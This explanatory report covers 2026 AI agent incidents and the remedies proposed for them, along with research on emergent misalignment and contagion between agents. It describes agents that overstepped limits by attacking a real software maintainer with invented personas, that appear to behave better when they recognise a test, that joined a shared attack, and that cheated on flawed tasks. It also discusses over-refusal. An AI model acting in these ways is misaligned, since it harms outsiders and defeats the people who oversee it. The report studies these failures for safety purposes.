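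Flawed training tasks are another possible cause. Anthropic reports that in spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped changing them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems such as rewarding cheating or being impossible to complete. To test the effect of such tasks, researchers trained a model on 80 that were open to cheating. That model carried out a simplified, simulated version of the Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did so. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5, whose rate of biased reasoning fell during training.

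### AISI's test with deliberate internet access

AISI's staff deliberately left the agents' internet access open so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this had been common practice. The risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and AISI had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved.

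On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. In the worst case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said several cases had come close to causing it.

The exercise comprised 122 runs with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. That figure exaggerates the difference between Mythos 5 and the other models, because one agent can take many actions in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs affected, which allows a fairer comparison.

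| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Calculating these rates requires a count of uneventful runs, which most records of AI incidents lack. The runs were not fully independent, however. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier run had.

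AISI blamed both the agent and the test. The agent persisted with a hard task until it found routes that involved deceiving people. In some runs a misconfigured prompt had made the task look impossible within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the correct instructions. Nobody had told them to avoid using the internet this way, because AISI thought a model with alignment training would not need that instruction, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened.

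Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the lack of monitoring matters most. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he says the summer's incidents had different causes but had this in common. Monitoring would probably have cut all of them short, but its absence does not explain why Mythos 5 went wrong so much more often than the other models in the same test.

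### Sixteen edits and a prohibition

AISI's researchers then ran their own version of resampling, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They reran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16, with a simulator in place of the internet.

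Mythos 5 continued the attack in every rerun, even with all 16 additions. Yet with only about four additions, it usually answered correctly when the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, so the added information did affect its answers.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still continued in 3 of 25 reruns, and with so few reruns the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The count includes any rerun in which the model prepared an attack without completing it. AISI acknowledges that developers would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight.

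Rules also seem to work better when the model has read them recently. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. This may be why one blunt sentence about the public internet stopped the model in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 statements in an older summary made no difference in AISI's. Anthropic's original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction given at the start would have had a long time to lose its effect.

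AISI's researchers also found 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many real programmers do. Another was that the date was in 2026, which had also misled Mythos 5 in the Anthropic incident. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for thinking the maintainer was real. Random confusion would produce errors in both directions, so this pattern is evidence that the models' reasoning was biased. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

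Mythos 5 was the worst case, but five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often continued the attack in conditions where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real.

### Evaluation awareness and the newer models

To find out how widespread the behaviour was, AISI tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges. The most serious stage was an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

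| Developer | Model | Runs that reached the most serious stage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Some of the low figures may understate the risk. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if there were fewer of them. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more memory.

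The newest Anthropic models raise a different doubt. In their reasoning, they usually described an attack as harmful or out of scope, as a developer would hope. But they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise the exercise as an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the alignment tests it does not recognise as tests, and never attacks in those it does. If it recognises 2% of the tests, it will attack in about 59% of them. A later version that recognises 95% will attack in 3%, but could still behave as badly as the first version outside the tests. A developer looking only at the two scores would conclude that the fault was almost gone.

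A model can also guess that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting a test of its alignment. It may then attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so the test tends to overstate, rather than understate, how often it would attack real people. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the replies it received as fabricated in 89% of runs, which makes its 32% result difficult to interpret. AISI still advises testers to take such attacks seriously, because the models in the original incidents had also described real people as simulated.

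XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between the two organisations over whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the newer models' behaviour. Anthropic's experiment with the impossible tasks supports the training explanation, since it started from the same half-trained model and varied the training that followed. But training of that kind might also make a model better at recognising tests that resemble it. AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. That seems right for now, because both explanations predict the same low scores in a simulation, and testing the models on real people would be indefensible.

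### METR's independent review

Both organisations had a stake in the events they were investigating. Anthropic had trained the model and commissioned some of the tests, and AISI had designed its own tests. Both asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. Anthropic's agreement, announced on 9 September, gives METR broad access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

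As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on either set of incidents. Two other METR reviews from the autumn are easy to mistake for those findings. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from a company report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. METR had much better access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but that review concerns AI that speeds up AI research.

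### Changes to the tests and the models

Anthropic was able to change both the tests and the models, while AISI controlled only its tests.

| | Changes to testing | Changes to models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No internet access by default in cybersecurity tests; checks that the isolation works and that the task can be solved; monitoring that blocks attempts to escape and ends the run; the same rules for outside testers | Repair or removal of flawed training tasks; more training in when to stop; new tests for biased reasoning and recklessness before release |
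| AISI | Finer controls on internet access, which staff must now justify each time; monitoring during the run; checks that the task can be solved as intended | None directly, though it shared its findings with Anthropic |

AISI also began looking for similar behaviour it might have missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time it disclosed the incident.

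In one of its changes, Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open. The old sentence described the test environment, so it stopped limiting the models once a misconfiguration made it false.

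## What each explanation recommends, and when it is the wrong remedy

Unlike Anthropic after the incidents of summer 2026, most organisations can change either a model or its surroundings, but not both.

### Eight remedies compared

Retraining, release tests and capability limits change models or restrict which ones developers build and release. The other remedies in the table leave the model as it is. The times in the table are approximate.

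| Remedy | Who can act | What it reaches | How fast | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer | Every product that adopts the new version | Weeks to months | Situations unlike the training; customers who keep the old version |
| Release tests | The developer or an outside evaluator | Every copy released afterward | Before launch | Settings the tests leave out; evaluation awareness |
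| Capability limits | Developers acting together, or governments | Every developer that takes part | Slow to agree | A poor measure; developers that stay out |
| Narrower permissions | The organisation using the agent | One deployment | Minutes to hours | Work that needs the permission; staff who restore it; an agent that finds another route |
| Isolation from the internet | Whoever runs the computers | One deployment or test | Hours to days | A wrong setting; tasks that need a connection |
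| Human checks | The organisation using the agent | One deployment | Days, with a delay on every task | Haste, habit and misleading descriptions |
| Downstream defences, such as email scanning | Email providers, banks, software maintainers | One kind of attack, whichever model helped | Months to years | A new method; more attacks than defenders can handle |
| Social resilience | Governments and institutions | A whole society | Years | Lack of money; harm that nobody can reverse |

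The office can't apply most of the remedies that would protect the most people, and the ones it can apply right away protect only itself. If a vendor takes three months to retrain the agent, an office with a 20% yearly risk of losing its records has about a 5% chance of losing them while it waits (1 − 0.8<sup>0.25</sup>). It therefore makes sense to narrow the agent's permissions first, even if the model is the real problem.

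Companies supply some of these remedies without outside pressure. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that markets work well when a danger is immediate and obvious to the customer. Sales of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or falls on other people. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, with CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer. Stopping that damage took decades of research and an international treaty. On this reasoning, a vendor has a strong motive to correct an agent that deletes its customers' files, but a weaker one to stop those customers from using the agent to defraud strangers.

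### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone can keep a copy, and a later correction only affects people who choose to switch to the corrected version.

Users can also remove safeguards by fine-tuning, a short round of additional training. Nielsen describes an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group with two versions of Llama 2, an old Meta model. Participants asked openly malicious questions about how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused. The other had been fine-tuned, for a few hundred dollars, to remove refusals, and it gave some participants nearly all the key information. Participants might have found the same information elsewhere, more slowly, so the experiment shows how weak the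 safeguard was better than it shows how much danger the model added.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a stronger precaution, but others can put it back. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a biological model, on about 128,000 genomes but excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. The finished model performed very badly when users asked it for human viruses. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen is nearly certain that fine-tuning would undo this, and Evo 2's developers also warned that it might. Researchers have a good reason to do it, because gene therapy relies on viruses that can enter human cells.

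When a model can be downloaded, release is the developer's last chance to prevent harm, and any later protection has to come from the conditions in which the model is deployed. But an office that downloads a model also gains some control, because it can run the model on a machine with no internet connection and the vendor cannot change that copy.

### Blaming the model for a problem in its surroundings

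If the danger depends on something the model has no information about, training it to be more careful mostly makes it refuse harmless requests. Paul Röttger and colleagues measured such refusals in *XSTest* (2023), using 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. One is how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program. Llama 2 refused more than a third of the questions outright. Better training can teach a model what "kill" means here, but the model still cannot tell an honest request for an email from a fraudulent one when both are worded the same way.

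Agents can be needlessly cautious without refusing anything. Suppose the vendor retrains the office agent to ask for approval before each deletion, and the database contains 2,000 duplicates. An employee who has approved 1,500 harmless deletions is unlikely to notice the one that removes a real customer. The office would do better to make a backup and let the agent work.

A better model can also lead people to drop other precautions. In the earlier example, an office with a careless model and narrow permissions had a 1% yearly risk of losing its records. If the office buys the careful model and then restores broad permissions because it trusts the new agent, its risk rises to 2%, even though the model is safer.

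### Blaming the surroundings for a fault in the model

Suppose instead that the agent ignores warnings wherever it runs, and the office responds to the loss only by narrowing the agent's permissions in the customer database. Nobody thinks to check the agent, because the office recorded the loss as a permissions problem. The next year the office gives the same agent broad permissions in the payroll system, the shared drive and the company website. If each system has a 20% yearly risk of a serious loss and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss that year is about 49% (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>). With the careful model, it would be about 6% (1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>).

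If customers report only that they set the permissions wrongly, the vendor has no reason to look for a fault in the system. Anthropic's July account of its cybersecurity incidents carried this risk. Cutting the exercises off from the internet would have protected outsiders from further tests, but it would not have corrected Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which would still have affected the people who use the model.

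The office can guard against both mistakes by repeating the failed task on a copy of the database. It should try a different model with the same permissions, and then the original model with narrower ones. If the different model stops at the warning, the office has evidence of a fault to report to the original model's vendor. If the original model responds to a blocked command by looking for another way to delete the records, narrower permissions will not be enough. The office needs to repeat each test several times, since an agent may heed a warning on one attempt and ignore it on the next.

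### Whether to pay for a second remedy

Once an office has applied one remedy, another may no longer be worth paying for. Suppose losing the records would cost $50,000, the careful model costs an extra $2,000 a year, and narrowing the permissions costs $500 a year in staff time.

| Choice | Yearly risk | Expected loss | Cost of remedies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 20% | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
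| Careful model | 2% | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Narrow permissions | 1% | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Both | 0.1% | $50 | $2,500 | $2,550 |

The careful model is worth buying for an office that keeps broad permissions, because it reduces the expected loss by $9,000. After the office has narrowed the permissions, the same model reduces the expected loss by only $450. A hospital that would lose $1 million should buy the careful model even if it has narrowed permissions, because the model would still reduce its expected loss by $9,000. With these figures, using both remedies is worthwhile if a loss would exceed about $222,000 ($2,000 ÷ 0.009).

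Other remedies prevent more harm together than the sum of what each prevents alone. Suppose an employee has to approve an agent's permanent deletions and relies on the agent's description of each one. Suppose also that, out of 100 harmful deletions, the employee stops 10 if the descriptions are misleading and 90 if the agent has been trained to describe its actions honestly. Without anyone reading the descriptions, that training would prevent none of the deletions. Anthropic's AI monitor similarly relied on the agent's own account when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated.

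The office also needs both kinds of remedy if it cannot take away the dangerous permission, as when an agent must be able to delete things in order to remove duplicates.

### Limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a much broader remedy, an agreement among AI companies on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

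OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on superintelligence does not assume that the models are faulty. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limit would apply to models, but where it should be set would depend on how well people can supervise the models, which is part of the deployment environment.

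Another reason for the proposal is that OpenAI wants shared rules to keep cautious companies from falling behind their competitors. It says that it paused its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin points out, the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. Without enforcement, a company that broke the agreement would keep the resulting advantage, like a board in Critch's example that drops its meetings while its rivals continue theirs.

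Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would forbid developers to go below a certain perplexity.

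Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He considers loss a far better guide to capability than the amount of computing used in training. However, he has three objections to basing a limit on loss, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in full in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*.

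Kaplan first objects that loss does not measure most of what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a broad measure of capability. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

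He also thinks developers could easily make the figure look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity, because it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero.

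A milder trick would be harder to notice. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 (a perplexity of about 7.4). Its developer then trains it to give the correct token a probability of one in a billion 1% of the time, always in cases that hardly matter in use. The loss rises to about 2.19 (0.99 × 2.0 + 0.01 × 20.7) and the perplexity to about 8.9, although the model is as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data to catch such tricks.

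Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because flawed training tasks can teach models to cheat. A limit meant to keep people in control could therefore cause more faults in AI systems. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

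Larsen and colleagues also warn that while a limit held, companies could go on discovering better training methods without using them, and a company that later broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. They think further training may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support even a simple perplexity limit, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and companies could improve the rules later. That is a fair case for starting with an imperfect measure, but the measure would fail if companies treated the limit on pretraining as sufficient and never agreed on limits for the rest of training.

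### Fire codes and matches

Nielsen would put more effort into changing the world that AI acts on. In *Which Future?* he writes, "We don't address the challenge of fire by putting guardrails on matches". Societies instead use less flammable materials, enforce building codes, and pay for alarms and fire brigades. By his figures, the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014.

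He thinks similar measures could protect people from engineered diseases. Laboratory space built to contain dangerous germs costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco, which suggests that a rich society could afford much safer buildings if epidemics became frequent or severe enough.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) also argues that aligning models can increase the risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a successful product, and that success attracted money for building more powerful systems. Armed forces and others will want models without the same restrictions, so not all models would be aligned. If he is right, a remedy for faults in models can increase the danger from the conditions in which they are deployed, much as Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining could increase the number of faults.

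The history of fire safety supports Nielsen less than he suggests, because people did change matches. Safety matches light only when struck on a prepared surface. In 1994 the United States began requiring child-resistant cigarette lighters. Smith, Greene and Singh estimated in *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard for child resistant cigarette lighters* (2002) that the requirement led to 58% fewer lighter fires started by children under five. Changing the source of the fire worked well here because it was cheap and every manufacturer had to do it.

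A more serious objection is that a match does not plan. Suppose a building has 100 fire doors, each with a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. A fire that reaches one door at random has a 1% chance of getting through, but an intruder who can try all 100 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Some agents in the 2026 incidents behaved more like the intruder, trying one route after another. Defences against such an agent have to be much more reliable than defences against an accident. The agent's disposition also matters, because it affects whether the agent tries to get through at all.

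Nielsen accepts that AI systems may act on agendas of their own, but considers this less important than how much power they provide, whether a person or a machine uses it. An arsonist also has an agenda, and a well-aligned system could help carry it out. This is a good reason to build defences even if every leading developer solves alignment, but it doesn't justify neglecting the models, especially since he concedes in *Which Future?* that starting a fire is much easier than defending against it, and that society's defences improve only as fast as its institutions do.

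### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more optimistic about institutions. In November they announced STABL, a research organisation to study how society can adapt to advanced AI. They expect models to keep improving quickly and highly capable ones to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on aligning models or restricting who has them. They favour using many defences at once and call resilience the most neglected.

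Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Two small examples are the office's backup and a hospital's ability to treat patients while its computers are down. Neither organisation needs to predict which model will cause trouble.

Kapoor and colleagues think that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, and that this will determine how quickly AI has effects. But they do not think existing institutions are good enough. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make trials faster and more efficient, whereas some critics of AI point out the delay and stop there.

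Narayanan and Kapoor's view is also influenced by the harm a mistaken remedy could do. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology. Preparing only for an ordinary technology could be worse still if AI became an uncontrollable superintelligence, because no institution could recover from human extinction.

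Much therefore depends on how quickly AI could automate its own development. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test this regularly with long, open-ended research tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading agents produced. If agents start passing these tests, institutions may have less time to adapt than the resilience programme requires.

### Where the law places duties

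The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test their systems, explain how to use them and design them so that people can oversee them. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it becomes dangerous and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties too.

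These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The office agent would probably not count as high-risk while it tidies a customer database, but it would if the office used it to rank job applicants.

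The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Whether it is defective depends partly on the setting, because courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and what other products it will work with.

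Under the directive, a manufacturer also remains liable for the victim's whole loss even if someone else's action or omission contributed to it, so there is no need to divide the harm into shares that add up to 100%. The manufacturer may be able to recover money from the other person under national law. A court can reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault.

The office could not use the directive to recover the cost of its records, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. It would have to rely on its contract with the vendor. A family whose photographs the same agent deleted might have a claim, though probably not if they could restore them from a backup for free. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product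 can be liable for damage the product causes.

American states have concentrated on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

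Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. California may go further. Its legislators introduced two more bills, AB 1 and SB 27, on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz supports both but thinks SB 27 in particular needs more work.

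Putting these duties on developers makes sense for faults that a model has wherever it is deployed, but the laws are aimed at disasters. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The office's loss would fall far below that threshold. None of the three state laws in force or about to take effect would require the office to limit its agent's permissions or keep a backup.

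## Where the comparison with disease holds and where it fails

Most laws on AI treat it as a product, but people who compare AI risk with disease may treat AI as a germ, a patient, or a part of the environment that affects people's health, like polluted air. Each comparison suggests a different remedy. Doctors try to eliminate a germ and cure a patient, while a city with dirty air limits what factories and cars emit.

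### The prion theory

The 2026 essay that proposed a "prion theory" of AI treats AI as the pathogen. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause fatal brain diseases by making normal proteins misfold in the same way. Stanley Prusiner proposed them in 1982, when most biologists thought anything infectious needed genes, and won a Nobel Prize for the work in 1997.

The essay rejects the "viral theory" that an AI's danger lies in one component, and argues that it comes from the overall shape of any system that is very good at pursuing goals. Almost every goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has plenty of resources, so systems with quite different goals might all resist being shut down. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. The essay predicts that safety training will remove ordinary bad behaviour but leave this deeper tendency in place. It compares this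 to hospitals infecting patients with sterilised surgical instruments, which happened because prions survive treatment that kills bacteria.

Much of the comparison with prion disease is imagery. Nobody has defined a measurable "shape" for a network's reasoning, and the chemistry of proteins is not evidence about the mathematics of training. The biology also supports the argument less than it seems to, because even prion disease depends on a component that researchers can remove. In 1993 Charles Weissmann's group in Zurich reported that mice bred without the gene for the normal protein did not develop the disease.

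But the essay also makes claims that researchers can test, at least on today's models. One is that a dangerous disposition has no specific location in a model, so no local change will remove it. Another is that a new model can acquire the disposition by training on an affected model's output, even if that output never mentions it.

### Looking for a location

The best evidence on where the fault lies comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced much of this behaviour to internal features that represent kinds of character, including a "toxic persona". The misalignment increased when that feature was strengthened and decreased when it was weakened. A small amount of training on harmless examples could also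 reverse the misalignment, which the comparison with sterilised instruments would not lead us to expect.

Nadaf (2026) ran a more direct test in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. He had a model process the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. He then trained the model on bad examples while blocking that pattern of activity. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been trained on the bad examples produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

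These results count against the claim that no local change can work, but others fit the essay better. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the model's weights after the bad training, and the disposition survived all of them. After the most precise edit, the pattern formed again within the part he had cleared. Blocking the pattern during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. He tested only one model, of moderate size.

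*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found an intermediate result in four models. Training shifted only 7 to 27% of the features examined, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift, but most of the features that shifted furthest had no obvious connection with alignment. A fault can therefore be concentrated without being a single removable part. None of these experiments tested instrumental convergence, the essay author's greatest worry, which concerns systems more capable than those researchers have examined this way.

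### Spread through training data

Subliminal learning is the passing of a trait from one model to another through apparently unrelated data. In the usual experiment, researchers train a "teacher" model to favour an animal, have it write lists of numbers, and train a "student" model on the numbers. The student often comes to favour the same animal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how closely related the two models have to be for this to happen. They counted the runs in which a student's preference was stronger than in any control run, and measured how much the preference had risen in those runs.

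| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can pass between unrelated models, but they pass far more reliably between copies of the same model. The comparison with disease holds fairly well here, because prions also spread more easily within a species than between species.

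The comparison is weaker on how the trait spreads. According to the essay, AI dispositions spread as prions do, by shape alone and without carrying information. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched the originals in frequency but were otherwise unrelated to them. These lists still produced 40 to 92% of the effect in three small models of one family, and 5 to 36% in another family. The data therefore contained at least part of the trait as an ordinary statistical pattern, which a developer might be able to detect or disrupt. The trait in question, a fondness for elephants, is also very different from resistance to being shut down.

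### What an epidemic among agents would require

Agents can also influence each other without any training, through messages, shared files and stored memories. In July 2026, about 1,200 of the many agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another came to use the same unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that 533 agents were active on the board while some of them were attacking Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 quickly joined the attack.

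The agents' cheating looks like contagion, but it could also have a common cause, as when guests fall ill after eating the same bad meal. Many of the agents were copies of the same models, and OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, so they had similar reasons to cheat. Agents that found the board during the attack joined in soon afterward, which suggests that the board mattered. But the investigators analysed only agents that took part in the board, so their figures don't show how similar agents behaved without it.

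Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, set out what an epidemic explanation would need. An agent first goes wrong on its own. It then reaches other agents, some of which take up its plan and pass it on, until they correct themselves or somebody stops them. Whether the plan spreads depends on the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of other agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. In the simplest case,

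*R* = agents reached before the affected one stops × chance that each adopts the plan

Suppose an affected agent reaches four others and each has a 20% chance of adopting its plan. Then *R* is 0.8 (4 × 0.2), and a chain that starts with one agent will affect five on average, counting the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). If the chance of adoption is 50%, *R* is 2 and the plan can spread through the whole group. Limiting each agent to reaching one other would then lower *R* to 0.5. A developer could achieve the same by training the model until the chance of adoption was 12.5%. Because *R* is a product, it makes no sense to ask how much of an outbreak came from the model and how much from the connections, just as it made no sense to divide the office's loss between its model and its permissions.

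Wu and colleagues measured only some of what the formula requires.

| What an epidemic model needs | What could lower it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| How often agents go wrong on their own | Better training | Harm in 0–5% of ordinary tasks |
| How many agents an affected one reaches | Isolation | Some common test set-ups let supposedly separate agents exchange data; nobody measured how often they do |
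| How likely a recipient is to go along | Better training; fresh approval for each risky action | Harm in 40–95% of tasks after the researchers planted another model's harmful plan |
| How long an affected agent continues | Monitoring, resets, self-correction | Not measured |

The gap between 0–5% and 40–95% is the most important result. An agent that almost never starts something harmful may readily finish what another has started, so a developer who tests agents one at a time could miss the danger. The figures are rough, because the researchers ran each of four models only once on each of 20 tasks. Even a model that caused no harm in 20 ordinary tasks could have a true harm rate of nearly 14%. The researchers also planted the harmful plans themselves, so the experiment does not show an outbreak spreading from agent to agent.

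In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), *R* fell below 1 as the agents ran out of others to infect, much as in a human epidemic. Because *R* is an average, it does not show that a few agents did most of the spreading. The three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others. In such a group, protecting a few well-connected agents or shared files could reduce the spread more than slightly improving every agent. The typical time between infections was ten steps, but this mainly reflected how often the simulation gave each agent a turn.

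Some beliefs spread differently from germs. A single contact can transmit an infection, but a person may take up a new habit only after several friends have done so, which sociologists call complex contagion. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found complex contagion in two small models. They told an agent how many of its ten peers accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. When the claim was plausible, the agent became more likely than not to accept it once about three expert peers had done so, but it needed more than nine if it had been told the peers were unreliable.

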